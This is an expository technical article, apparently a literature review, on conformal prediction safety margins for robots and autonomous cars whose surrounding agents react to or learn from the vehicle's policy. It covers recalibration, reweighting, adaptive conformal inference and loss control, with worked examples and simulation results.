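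A faster solution assumes that the planner is smooth too, so that its commands change by at most a constant L_U per metre of radius. The product κ = β × L_U then limits how much the prediction errors can grow per metre of change in the radius. Let r be the radius in use, q the radius that the latest encounters call for, and R the next radius. The requirement is

R ≥ q + κ × |R − r|.

If the radius shrinks, |R − r| equals r − R, and the smallest solution is

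R = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

This is a weighted average of q and r, so the radius moves only part of the way towards q. If the radius has to grow, |R − r| equals R − r, and the smallest solution is

R = (q − κr) / (1 − κ).

Growth is possible only if κ is below 1. Otherwise every extra metre of radius could add at least a metre to the errors it has to cover.

Suppose the car uses a radius of 2 metres, the new encounters require 1.2 metres, and κ is 0.25. The next radius is (1.2 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.36 metres. This changes the radius by 0.64 metres, so errors may grow by a quarter of that, 0.16 metres. The new radius is just large enough to cover this growth, since 1.2 + 0.16 = 1.36. If the next batch of encounters requires 1.5 metres, the radius must grow to (1.5 − 0.34) / 0.75, or about 1.55 metres.

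The second measurement, 1.5 metres, should be rare if κ is correct, because a car using a margin of 1.36 metres would then need at most that much. Such a reading means either the sample was unlucky or an assumption is wrong. Designers can run this check after every round.

In the margin example with k = −0.5, the extra term prevents recalibration from making the margin too small. Plain recalibration reduced the margin from 0.6 metres to 0.3, but a car using 0.3 metres needs 0.45. With κ = 0.5, the robust rule gives (0.3 + 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.4 metres, exactly what a car using that margin needs.

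Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the new radius covers at least 1 − α of encounters under the new policy, and that the car is safe at least as often if the planner finds a feasible route. To allow for unlucky calibration samples, they set q at a stricter level. With 1,000 encounters, a 90 percent target and a 5 percent chance of an unlucky sample, q is the 939th smallest error, compared with the 901st under the ordinary formula. With fewer than 150 encounters, the stricter formula gives no radius. The 5 percent applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one unlucky sample could be as high as 100 percent, so a company that wants 95 percent confidence across all 20 should allow only 0.25 percent per round.

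They prove that the radius also converges if κ is below 1/3, given enough data and a fixed point, although safety in each round doesn't depend on convergence. The limit is 1/3 because the distance to the fixed point can be multiplied by as much as 2κ/(1 − κ) in rounds where the radius grows. In rounds where it shrinks, the factor is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. A radius that starts wide and only ever shrinks can therefore settle at higher values of κ than the theorem allows.

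### A car, a pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first simulation, a car drives past a pedestrian who would otherwise walk in a straight line but veers away more strongly as the car gets closer. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. They set a target of 90 percent coverage and ran each policy 1,000 times per round.

With the robust rule, the radius shrank from its wide starting value to about 0.78, slightly less than the required clearance of 0.8, and coverage stayed at or above the target throughout. Searching for the radius and using the formula gave the same final value. With plain recalibration, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius had stabilised. Two rules that relied on a single early calibration settled near 0.54. They gave the car a more efficient route, but their coverage also fell to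 nearly zero, so they provided no valid guarantee.

Coverage fell so far because the simulated pedestrians are nearly identical. A car with a very wide margin stays too far away to disturb them much, so the measured errors are small. When the car then comes closer, almost every pedestrian veers by a similar amount. Random motion changes a pedestrian's position by only about 0.1 over a whole run, so a radius that is slightly too small for one pedestrian is too small for nearly all of them. Coverage would probably fall less sharply with a more varied crowd. A prediction miss in this simulation is also not necessarily dangerous, because these pedestrians always move away from the car.

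The second simulation put one quadcopter among five others, with 200 calibration runs per round and κ set to 0.6. The radius started at 8 metres. The first runs required only about 1.31 metres, and the robust rule reduced the radius to 3.82 metres, as the shrinking formula predicts. By the fifth round the radius was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above 90 percent, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. The convergence theorem does not apply at κ = 0.6, but the shrinking factor is at most 0.75, which is consistent with the radius's steady decline.

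No quadcopter collided under any of the rules, including plain recalibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other five had been trained together in an environment where every quadcopter avoided collisions, so they kept clear of the ego quadcopter whatever margin it used and barely changed their behaviour when its policy changed. The experiment shows that the method can shrink a very cautious margin without losing coverage, but the other quadcopters reacted too little to test whether the sensitivity term is needed.

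### Teams of robots

Cherenson and Panagou offer better evidence on that question in their experiments. They extend the method to teams in which each type of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin. Changing one type's margin can affect the errors of every other type.

Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors are not independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore reduce each mission to one score per type of robot. They sort the robots' scores from smallest to largest and choose the one whose rank equals the number of robots that must stay within the margin. If four out of five must do so, they use the fourth smallest score. With five robots per mission, 300 missions provide 300 calibration cases rather than 1,500.

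The resulting guarantee applies to each mission as a whole, not to each robot. If in 90 percent of missions at least four of the five robots stay within their margin, a robot picked at random is guaranteed to do so only 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

After each batch of missions, the team chooses the smallest margins that cover the measured errors plus the sensitivity term for each type. If no such margins exist, it returns to its original wide margins, which the designers must know to be safe in every round.

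In one simulation, groups of three ground vehicles and three drones moved in formation around obstacles, with a target of 90 percent mission coverage. The full method kept coverage above the target for both types of robot through ten updates. When Cherenson and Panagou removed the sensitivity term, coverage fell below the target, and fewer robots avoided collisions after the first update. A version that calibrated each robot alone also fell below the target for drones after the fifth round, because it ignored changes in the other robots' margins. In a target-tracking simulation, coverage also did not consistently reach its target without the sensitivity term.

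This protection can make the margin shrink slowly. In the formation study, κ was 9.4 for ground vehicles and 10.3 for drones. The shrinking formula still works at such values, but each round can close at most about a tenth of the gap between the margin and the measured radius. Because κ exceeds 1, if a measured radius exceeds the current margin, the team cannot simply enlarge the margin and must return to the starting values.

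In the simulation of drones carrying a load together, mission coverage after five rounds was 99.9 percent for the light drones and 96.1 percent for the heavy ones. The margin had shrunk from 1.5 newtons to 0.16 for the light drones, but only to 1.48 for the heavy ones.

### Predictors that take the plan as input

The prediction can account for some of the other agents' reaction. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, trained a neural network that takes a car's planned speeds as an input. For a possible plan to brake, the network predicts how a pedestrian will walk in front of a braking car. The margin then has to cover only the network's errors in predicting that reaction.

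The planner alternates between optimising the speeds with the error bounds held fixed and looking up the bounds for the new speeds. If the new plan violates its own bounds, the car uses the previous plan. To find the bounds, Wang and colleagues divide the situations and plans into regions and calibrate each region separately. They assume that the distribution of errors changes only gradually within a region, and they raise the coverage level to compensate. If the distribution can change by up to 4 percentage points across a region, a 90 percent target requires the bound for 94 percent coverage.

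In simulations of a crossing with one, five and nine pedestrians, with 200 runs for each number, the planner succeeded in at least 99.5 percent of runs. A method that adjusts its margin after each error succeeded in 92.5 to 97 percent and drove more slowly. In a version with wind resistance, both methods succeeded every time.

This approach does not need a new margin every time the policy changes, as long as the calibration data include similar plans and the errors for a given situation and plan still follow the same distribution. A reactive agent can meet the second condition, but if pedestrians learn to respond differently to the same braking car, the network's predictions and error bounds both become outdated.

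### Reactions that jump

All these methods assume some form of smoothness, but a decision to yield or go is not smooth. Suppose a pedestrian crosses whenever the car is more than 3 seconds away. The pedestrian waits if the car would arrive in 2.99 seconds and crosses if it would arrive in 3.01. Three seconds later, the pedestrian's positions in the two cases are about 4 metres apart, though the car's plan has hardly changed, so no useful β describes this pedestrian. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a switch from yielding to crossing can cause a sharp shift, and Binny and Dixit rule out abrupt switching in the planner's constraints.

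The overall behavior of a population of such pedestrians can still change gradually, because people have different thresholds. If at most 2 percent of them have their threshold within any given tenth of a second, a plan that brings the car in 0.2 seconds earlier changes the decision of at most 4 percent. A radius wide enough to cover those people would have to span the whole crossing. The designers can instead calibrate the radius for 94 percent coverage and add the usual sensitivity term for everyone who doesn't change their mind. At least 90 percent of pedestrians then stay inside the tube.

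*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of conformal prediction that corrects for small changes in every score and large changes in a few. Designers must still find an upper limit on how many people will change their minds, and that number may be highest in the close encounters that matter most.

The car's planner can also change its commands completely as the radius grows, because passing behind the pedestrian may suddenly become better than passing in front. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive L_U for convex planning problems, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Collision avoidance is not convex, because a plan halfway between passing in front and passing behind would hit the pedestrian. Their search method compares the actual commands at each radius, so it needs β but not L_U. It may require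 a much wider radius when the route switches.

### An unknown sensitivity

The designers also need a number for β. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula, but it compounds the worst possible reaction at every time step, and they warn that the result can be far too cautious even for trips of moderate length. In their car and pedestrian example, the formula gives a β of about 190 over the 50 time steps for distances of at least 0.8. That β would allow for a change of 0.1 in the car's velocity moving the pedestrian by 19 units, but the simulated car can push a pedestrian by at most 5 units in the whole run.

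As a practical alternative, they suggest measuring the response at a range of radii and using the steepest change between any two of them. Under certain conditions on the data, this gives an upper limit with a known confidence. The small chance that the limit is too low adds to the chance that the overall guarantee fails. But the measurements may miss a threshold between two tested radii, and testing a radius that may be too small exposes people to the risk that the method is meant to avoid.

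If the estimate of κ is too low, the next radius will be too small. In the example above, the radius shrank from 2 metres to 1.36 with κ = 0.25. If the true value is 0.5, errors may have grown by 0.32 metres, and the car needs as much as 1.52 metres. The data recorded at 2 metres would not reveal the difference. The designers would find out from the next batch of encounters, after the car had driven with the smaller margin.

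### When the response rule itself drifts

The sensitivity term compares the same pedestrian under two policies. If pedestrians also learn between rounds, their paths can change even when the policy stays the same. Suppose this learning can move any path by at most d metres from one round to the next. The total change in the error is then at most d plus the reaction to the new policy, so the requirement becomes

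R ≥ q + d + κ × |R − r|.

This is a direct extension of the argument by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, not a published theorem. The solution is the same as before, with q + d replacing q. In the example with r = 2, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.25, a drift of up to 0.1 metres raises the next radius from 1.36 to 1.44 metres. The increase is slightly less than 0.1 because the radius now shrinks less, so there is less reaction to cover. When the radius has to grow, allowing for drift adds more than d to it.

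When growing boldness among drivers raised the 0.6 in the margin example by 0.1 metres per round, plain recalibration left a gap of 0.2 metres. The allowance closes that gap. If the car starts at the old equilibrium of 1.2 metres, with κ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the next margin is (1.2 + 0.1 − 0.6) / 0.5 = 1.4 metres. The car now needs 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.4 metres, so the margin is just large enough. The margin also matches the need in every later round, but it grows by 0.2 metres each time, so the guarantee lasts only until the planner runs out of feasible routes.

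The value of d must cover the full time between recording an encounter and using the resulting margin. If the company records for a month and then drives for a month, the oldest data may be two months out of date by the end. Recalibrating more often reduces d but leaves fewer encounters for each calibration.

Designers can sometimes track a change in behaviour instead of allowing for the worst case. Rahaman and colleagues consider behaviour that depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a model to generate synthetic encounters for the current density, calibrate on those, and add a correction for the difference between synthetic and real data. Behaviour may also depend on what other drivers have learned about the car, which is much harder to observe.

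Without a limit on the drift, no useful guarantee follows. Suppose the vehicles around the car receive a software update overnight. The designers would compute the same radius however much the update changed the vehicles' behaviour, because they would be using encounters recorded the day before. A long record of slow drift doesn't limit what the next update can change. Physical limits always provide some value of d, but rarely one small enough to be practical. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres per second may be 9 metres from the predicted position after 3 seconds, and a tube that wide would close most streets to the car.

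## Can old data be reweighted after the ego agent changes its policy?

Recalibrating in rounds requires driving under each new policy to find the margin it needs, and the sensitivity-based update also requires an upper limit on how strongly other agents react. Reweighting requires neither, because the designers reuse the recordings made under the old policy and give more weight to the encounters that the new policy makes more likely. This works as long as the other agents still follow the same response rule as in the recordings.

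### Counting some cases more than others

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced *weighted conformal prediction*, which weights each encounter by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. The next encounter also gets a weight, and the method treats its error as infinite because it is still unknown. The radius is the smallest recorded error for which the encounters with errors up to that size hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. With α = 0.1 and 99 recorded encounters that all have the same weight as the next one, this is the 90th smallest error, as in the ordinary method.

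Suppose 80 of 100 recorded encounters took place by day and 20 at night, and the company now plans to drive equally often by day and at night. Each daytime encounter gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each night-time encounter 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the next encounter is at night, the total weight including it is 102.5, and for 90 percent coverage, encounters with a combined weight of at most 10.25 may have errors larger than the radius. The next encounter counts for 2.5 of that, which leaves enough for three night-time recordings. If the largest errors all occurred at night, the radius is therefore the fourth largest recorded error, whereas the ordinary formula would use the tenth largest.

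The method assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of conditions changes but errors under any given condition follow the same distribution as before. The old data must also include every condition that can now occur. If a car never drove at night, for example, reweighting its data cannot make up for the missing night driving. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage requires exact or nearly exact weights.

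Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, after changing the mix of test conditions. With a 90 percent target, ordinary intervals covered 82.2 percent of cases on average and weighted ones covered 90.8 percent. Using weights estimated from the data gave 91.0 percent. Coverage varied more between trials than it did without a shift, because unequal weights reduce the *effective sample size*, commonly calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 100 encounters in the day and night example have an effective sample size of 64.

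### Why the response rule cancels

When the car's policy changes, the weight of an encounter depends on everything that both the car and the pedestrian did. The probability of a whole encounter is

P(start) × ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ ρ(bₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything that has happened before step t, aₜ is the car's action, and bₜ is the pedestrian's. The car's policy is π, the pedestrian's response rule is ρ, and ∏ means multiplying over all steps. If the company replaces π with π′, the starting conditions and the response rule appear both above and below the line in the ratio, so they cancel. The weight is

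∏ π′(aₜ | hₜ) / π(aₜ | hₜ).

The designers wrote the old and new ego policies, so they can calculate the weights exactly without a model of the pedestrian. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for groups of agents in which only the ego agents change their policies.

For example, suppose a car approaching a pedestrian either slows early or keeps its speed. The old policy slows early in 80 percent of encounters, and the new policy does so in 40 percent. Suppose also that pedestrians cross in 90 percent of encounters when the car slows early and in 15 percent when it keeps its speed.

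| Encounter | Old policy | New policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car slows, pedestrian crosses | 72% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Car slows, pedestrian waits | 8% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Car keeps speed, pedestrian crosses | 3% | 9% | 3 |
| Car keeps speed, pedestrian waits | 17% | 51% | 3 |

The weights are 0.4/0.8 and 0.6/0.2. Pedestrians cross in 75 percent of encounters under the old policy and 45 percent under the new one, and the weights fully account for this reaction. They would do so even if the reaction were abrupt, as with the pedestrian who crosses whenever the car is more than 3 seconds away, for whom no useful β exists.

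The response rule also cancels when pedestrians react to something nobody recorded, such as being in a hurry, as long as the car's choices did not depend on it and hurried pedestrians are as common as before. But the car's own actions must be recorded, so Kuipers and colleagues predict them along with everyone's movements. An earlier single-agent method, *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022), predicts only the outcome and has to estimate the weights, which adds an error term to its coverage guarantee.

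### When the others have learned in the meantime

If the response rule has changed from ρ to ρ′ since the recordings, the correct weight is

∏ π′(aₜ | hₜ) / π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ ρ′(bₜ | hₜ) / ρ(bₜ | hₜ).

The designers know only the first product. Suppose pedestrians have learned that the car eventually brakes for them even when it keeps its speed at first, and they now cross in front of it in 30 percent of such encounters instead of 15. The third row of the table then has a probability of 18 percent under the new policy and a correct weight of 6, but the designers still use 3.

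The designers assign those encounters 9 percent of the weight. If the predictor is off by more than 0.8 metres only in those encounters, designers with plenty of recordings will conclude that 0.8 metres is enough for 90 percent coverage, but the actual coverage is 82 percent.

Kuipers and colleagues cite a bound under which using the wrong weights lowers coverage by at most half the average gap between those weights and the correct ones. In this example the bound is 9 percentage points, which equals the drop from 91 to 82 percent. But calculating the bound requires knowing the correct weights.

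The pedestrians' learning changes neither the weights nor the effective sample size, because both depend only on the car's two policies and the old recordings. The designers therefore need new encounters to detect the problem. Even weights that are correct on the first day can become wrong as people get used to the new policy. Language models that influence one another pose a related problem for reweighting.

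Someone who knows every agent's policy can calculate the missing factor. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues trained teams of units in the video game StarCraft. Each unit learned from stored experience that went out of date as its teammates learned. The researchers stored the probability of the teammates' actions with each experience, and later weighted the experience by the ratio of the current probability to the stored one. They could do this because they were training all the units. A company could do the same for its own fleet, but not for pedestrians or other companies' cars.

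### Planners without randomness and long trips

The planners in the previous sections compute a single best command for each situation. If the old planner brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the new one at 2.1, the recorded encounters could not have happened under the new policy, so every recording gets a weight of zero. Computing the ratio for encounters under the new policy would require dividing by zero.

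Random variation in the car's commands makes the ratio usable only if it is large compared with the change in policy. Suppose the old and new commands differ by 0.1 at each of 20 steps, and the designers add independent bell-curve noise to each command. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 1,000 old recordings are as informative as about 7 made under the new policy. With a standard deviation of 1, they are as informative as about 820, but the car brakes erratically.

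Weights also multiply over time. Suppose the old policy chooses between two commands with equal probability at each step, and the new policy chooses the first 60 percent of the time. Each step then multiplies an encounter's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 20 steps, the weights range from about 0.01, if the car always chose the second command, to about 38, if it always chose the first. The effective size of 1,000 recordings is about 456 after 20 steps and about 20 after 100.

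The weight of the next encounter is also a problem because it depends on what the car will do during the encounter, which is not yet known when the car needs its prediction set. Kuipers and colleagues therefore use the largest weight that any trajectory in the set could have. If this weight is more than a share α of the total weight, the radius is infinite. With a largest weight of 38, a finite radius for 90 percent coverage requires about 345 recordings. After 100 steps of the same policy change, the largest possible weight is 83 million, and a finite radius would require about 745 million recordings.

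Kuipers and colleagues cannot calculate the largest weight exactly, so they search for it in simulated encounters. The simulation uses a learned model of the other agents, so in practice their method still depends on one. If the search misses the largest weight, the set may be too small.

The test used three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. One, the ego agent, changed its policy to move downwards more often. The other two could see it and react, but their policies stayed fixed. With a 95 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction lost up to 20 percent of its coverage. The weighted method's coverage stayed on target until the added downward probability reached 20 percent, then fell somewhat below target because the search underestimated the largest weight. At most 6.6 percent of the prediction sets were unbounded.

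In a second test, the ego agent raced two other cars. At the largest policy change reported, ordinary coverage was 93.0 percent and weighted coverage was 95.5 percent. The opponents followed preset lines around the track, so this test shows little about how other agents react. Kuipers and colleagues left out results for larger changes, where the guarantee can become trivial because the ratio "can quickly explode". Cherenson and Panagou also note that the guarantee is only marginal.

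### When the data determine the policy

The discussion so far has assumed that the new policy does not depend on the calibration data. But it does when designers set a margin from recorded encounters and build it into the planner. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*, in which the data influence which cases come next but the rule that links each case to its outcome stays fixed.

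Fannjiang and colleagues apply this to protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes a new one, and they want to know how far to trust its prediction for that protein. The proposal depends on the measurements. To calculate the weight of a measured protein, they therefore swap it with the new one, retrain the model, and work out how likely the retrained model would be to propose the measured protein.

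In tests on fluorescent proteins with a 90 percent target, coverage stayed close to the target and never exceeded 92.4 percent. Coverage was also close to 90 percent in a second test, on proteins from the shell of a virus. But when the design method moved furthest from known proteins, more than 17 percent of the designs received an infinite prediction set. The work involves no other agents. Only the designer's own model learns, and a protein's brightness doesn't change in response to predictions about it.

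Fannjiang and colleagues also describe a simpler option, which is to split the data, choose the policy using one part, and calibrate on the other with ordinary weights. For a car, this method can check an existing margin but can't be used to set a new one, because a new radius changes the car's policy again.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to many rounds in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. They proved that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution of old and new cases that has a probability density. Each case's weight is the probability that it came last, given the values of all the cases but not their order. Calculating the weights requires the density of every possible ordering, and 99 calibration cases plus a new one have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings.

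Formally, the theorem also covers drivers who learn, but the density would then have to describe how they learn, which the designers don't know. To get a practical method, Prinster and colleagues assume that the rule linking cases to outcomes stays fixed. That rule then cancels, as the pedestrian's response rule did, leaving only the algorithm's own choices. They consider only the last few rounds to keep the calculation manageable.

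In a protein design experiment with ten rounds, versions of the method that accounted for the last three or four rounds kept their target coverage while simpler methods lost it, although some intervals were infinite. Coverage also held over 70 rounds in which an algorithm chose which data to collect next. These experiments didn't include other agents either.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

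Exploding weights indicate that the new policy has moved too far from the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the old data to decide how far the new policy may move. The method starts with a trusted policy, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy optimised for performance. It caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the trusted one, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

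If the old policy in the table is the trusted one and β is 2, the probability of keeping speed falls from 60 to 40 percent. The probability of slowing is also 40 percent, so each becomes 50 percent after rescaling. If the dangerous encounters are those in which the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian crosses, they make up 7.5 percent of encounters, compared with 3 percent under the trusted policy and 9 percent under the unrestricted one.

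The method chooses β by starting near the trusted policy and raising β step by step. At each value it estimates the risk by reweighting the old data, with an allowance for the unseen next case, and it stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerated level. Choosing the best-performing policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable would favour policies whose risk happened to be underestimated. For the stepwise search, the theorem limits the average risk to the tolerated level plus a term for how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced. This limit holds for exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate, so the experiments use approximations.

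In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences that had to satisfy a set of constraints. Without a limit, over 80 percent of its proposals eventually violated them. The method kept violations near the chosen level, and moderate limits slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts. For a long trip, however, a limit can allow little change. If the ratio for a sequence of 100 commands may not exceed 2, the ratio per command can average only about 1.007.

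These experiments include no other agents, and a footnote restricts the central argument to a stationary environment. Restricting the ego agent's policy does not limit what other agents learn. If pedestrians start crossing twice as often in front of a car that keeps its speed, the share of dangerous encounters rises from 7.5 to 15 percent under the restricted policy and from 3 to 6 percent under the trusted one.

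## Does correcting the margin after every error protect against agents that keep learning?

The methods so far need either a fixed response rule or a limit on how fast it changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which needs neither. ACI widens the prediction set after every miss and narrows it slightly otherwise, so the share of misses approaches α whatever the other agents do, even if they learn or know the method. However, this guarantee limits only the share of misses, so a learning agent can still choose when they happen.

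### The update and its proof

ACI uses a list of past errors, as ordinary conformal prediction does, but changes which error on the list serves as the radius. In round t, the radius is the error that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors do not exceed. A round is one prediction, which may cover a whole encounter or a single time step. After the round, the method updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

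Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The proof first bounds the level αₜ. If αₜ falls below 0, the prediction set contains every possible behaviour, so a miss is impossible and the level must rise. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the level must fall. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

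Adding up the updates over T rounds cancels all the levels in between and leaves

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T on the right.

Both levels on the right lie in a limited range, so the difference between the number of misses and its target stays bounded however long the car drives. Gibbs and Candès divide by T and conclude that the miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). If the level starts at 0.1, this bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019 after 1,000 rounds, so the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 10 percent.

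The full 1.9-point limit applies only to having too few misses. The limit on extra misses is much tighter because the level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.05, so the car can have at most 0.15/0.05 = 3 misses more than the target of 100.

The proof does not depend on how the other agents choose their behaviour, so it holds even if they know the step size, the list of errors and the current radius. However, the car must observe every outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies the case where only outcomes inside the set are observed.

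Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of share prices. Its coverage over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain, while a method with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 because larger steps make the prediction sets swing between too wide and too narrow. With that step, ACI guarantees only that the error rate over 1,000 rounds will be within 18.1 percentage points of the 10 percent target.

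### Choosing when to miss

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 rounds are close encounters, in which a miss could mean a collision. If all 50 are misses, and so are 50 of the other 950 rounds, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent but coverage in close encounters is zero. ACI would not respond to this concentration of misses in close encounters. If a miss occurs every tenth round, and every second miss is in a close encounter, the level drops from 0.1 to 0.055 after each miss and returns to 0.1 nine hits later. The car's records would look the same if all the misses were harmless.

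This can happen without any intent, because people are often hardest to predict at close range. A learning agent can also cause it, and can prepare for it by behaving predictably. Suppose another company's delivery vans meet the car every day and stay inside its tube for 80 rounds. The level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the radius shrinks to the median of past errors. The vans can then leave the tube 12 times in a row before the set becomes infinite. Their planner only has to learn that the car leaves less room after the vans have behaved predictably for a while, which it can do without any information about ACI.

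### Infinite and empty sets

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a method can reach 90 percent coverage without making any real predictions, by returning the set of all behaviours in 90 percent of rounds and the empty set in the rest. A car using these sets would stand still in 90 percent of rounds and drive without a margin in the rest.

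Learning agents can push ACI towards this pattern. In the extreme case from the first section, where every error is larger than the one before, ordinary conformal prediction has no coverage. ACI takes every finite radius from the list of past errors, so each one is too small. After the first few rounds, it settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine infinite sets. Coverage is 90 percent, as guaranteed, but the car can hardly drive.

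A common variant of ACI adjusts the radius directly, adding 0.9η after a miss and subtracting 0.1η after a hit, where η is the step size. If errors grow by 1 millimetre per round and η is 5 centimetres, the miss rate settles at 12 percent without the variant producing infinite sets. The guarantee requires an upper limit B on the errors, and the number of misses can differ from the target by up to (B + η)/η. If B is 5 metres, the difference can be as large as 101 misses, so the miss rate after 1,000 rounds could be as high as 20 percent.

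*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that no method can guarantee coverage in each individual round for arbitrary sequences unless its prediction sets include every possible outcome, so the paper studies coverage averaged over time.

### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) applied ACI to motion planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. Their planner keeps a separate level for each number of steps ahead that it predicts. It can score a forecast only when the predicted moment arrives, so it updates the six-step level, for example, using the forecast made six steps earlier. It needs no calibration data collected beforehand.

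Their safety theorem allows the other agents' movements to depend on the robot's, which earlier work by Lindemann and colleagues ruled out. If the planner finds a feasible route at every step, the probability of satisfying the safety constraint, averaged over T steps, is at least the target minus a term proportional to 1/T. But the planner updates 20 times a second, so a 5 percent allowance permits an average of one unsafe step per second. A 3-second encounter during a 10-minute trip is only 0.5 percent of the steps, so the robot could be unsafe throughout the encounter without exceeding the allowance.

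Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two allowed failure rates. At 5 percent, the planner was feasible in 80.9 percent of runs and avoided the frisbee in all of those. At 2.5 percent, it was feasible in 83.8 percent and avoided the frisbee in 99.2 percent of those. Two comparison methods were feasible more often, in 87 to 98 percent of runs, but kept the drone farther away than necessary. They attribute the planner's infeasible runs to sudden changes in the size of the sets when the step is too large. A frisbee doesn't react to or learn from the drone, so the simulation could not test the theorem's main advantage.

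Capping the radius avoids infinite sets. Dixit and colleagues propose basing the cap on how fast an obstacle can accelerate, which holds for any agent that obeys the same physical limits. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead sets the cap from recorded trajectories, for robots that plan with a world model (a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop). This cap makes the sets more practical, but the paper's coverage theorem assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the recorded ones. A learning agent can violate that assumption, which ACI without a cap does not require.

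### Controlling loss instead of coverage

A miss by a pedestrian on the far side of a square doesn't affect the car, yet ACI widens the set after it. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) developed *conformal decision theory* to avoid this, in a paper of the same name. The designers choose a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a decision turned out. They then adjust a number λ, which controls how boldly the robot acts:

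λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − lossₜ).

Here ε is the acceptable average loss. The proof adds up the updates, as for ACI, and shows that the average loss over the first t rounds is at most ε plus ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t, whatever the other agents do.

The constants λ_safe and K come from an extra assumption that if the robot keeps λ at or below λ_safe for K rounds, its average loss over those rounds will be acceptable in every possible situation. A method that outputs prediction sets always meets this condition because it can return the whole space. But a robot may have no equally safe action, since another vehicle can hit it even when it stands still.

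Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method by having a simulated robot find its way among pedestrians in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset. They aimed to keep the robot an average of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| ACI, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes, in all three |
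| Loss control, smallest step | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Loss control, three larger steps | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
| Most cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

With a large enough step, loss control was faster than ACI and avoided collisions. But every planner in the table met the target for average distance, including the one that ignored pedestrians, so meeting the target cannot explain why only some runs were safe.

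With ACI, the robot sometimes collided with pedestrians because the prediction sets grew too slowly for it to swerve in time. At other times the sets left no feasible route, so the robot stopped and pedestrians walked into it. The pedestrians' movements were recorded beforehand, so they could not react to the robot. Real pedestrians might have avoided it, or learned that it stops.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the same idea to robots that do not communicate. The robot uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety that the controller must not let fall too quickly. How quickly it falls depends on the other agents' movements, which the robot has to predict. The method adds λ to the constraint and tightens the constraint when the predictions were too optimistic. The loss in each period is the largest gap between the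 predicted and true constraints across all nearby agents.

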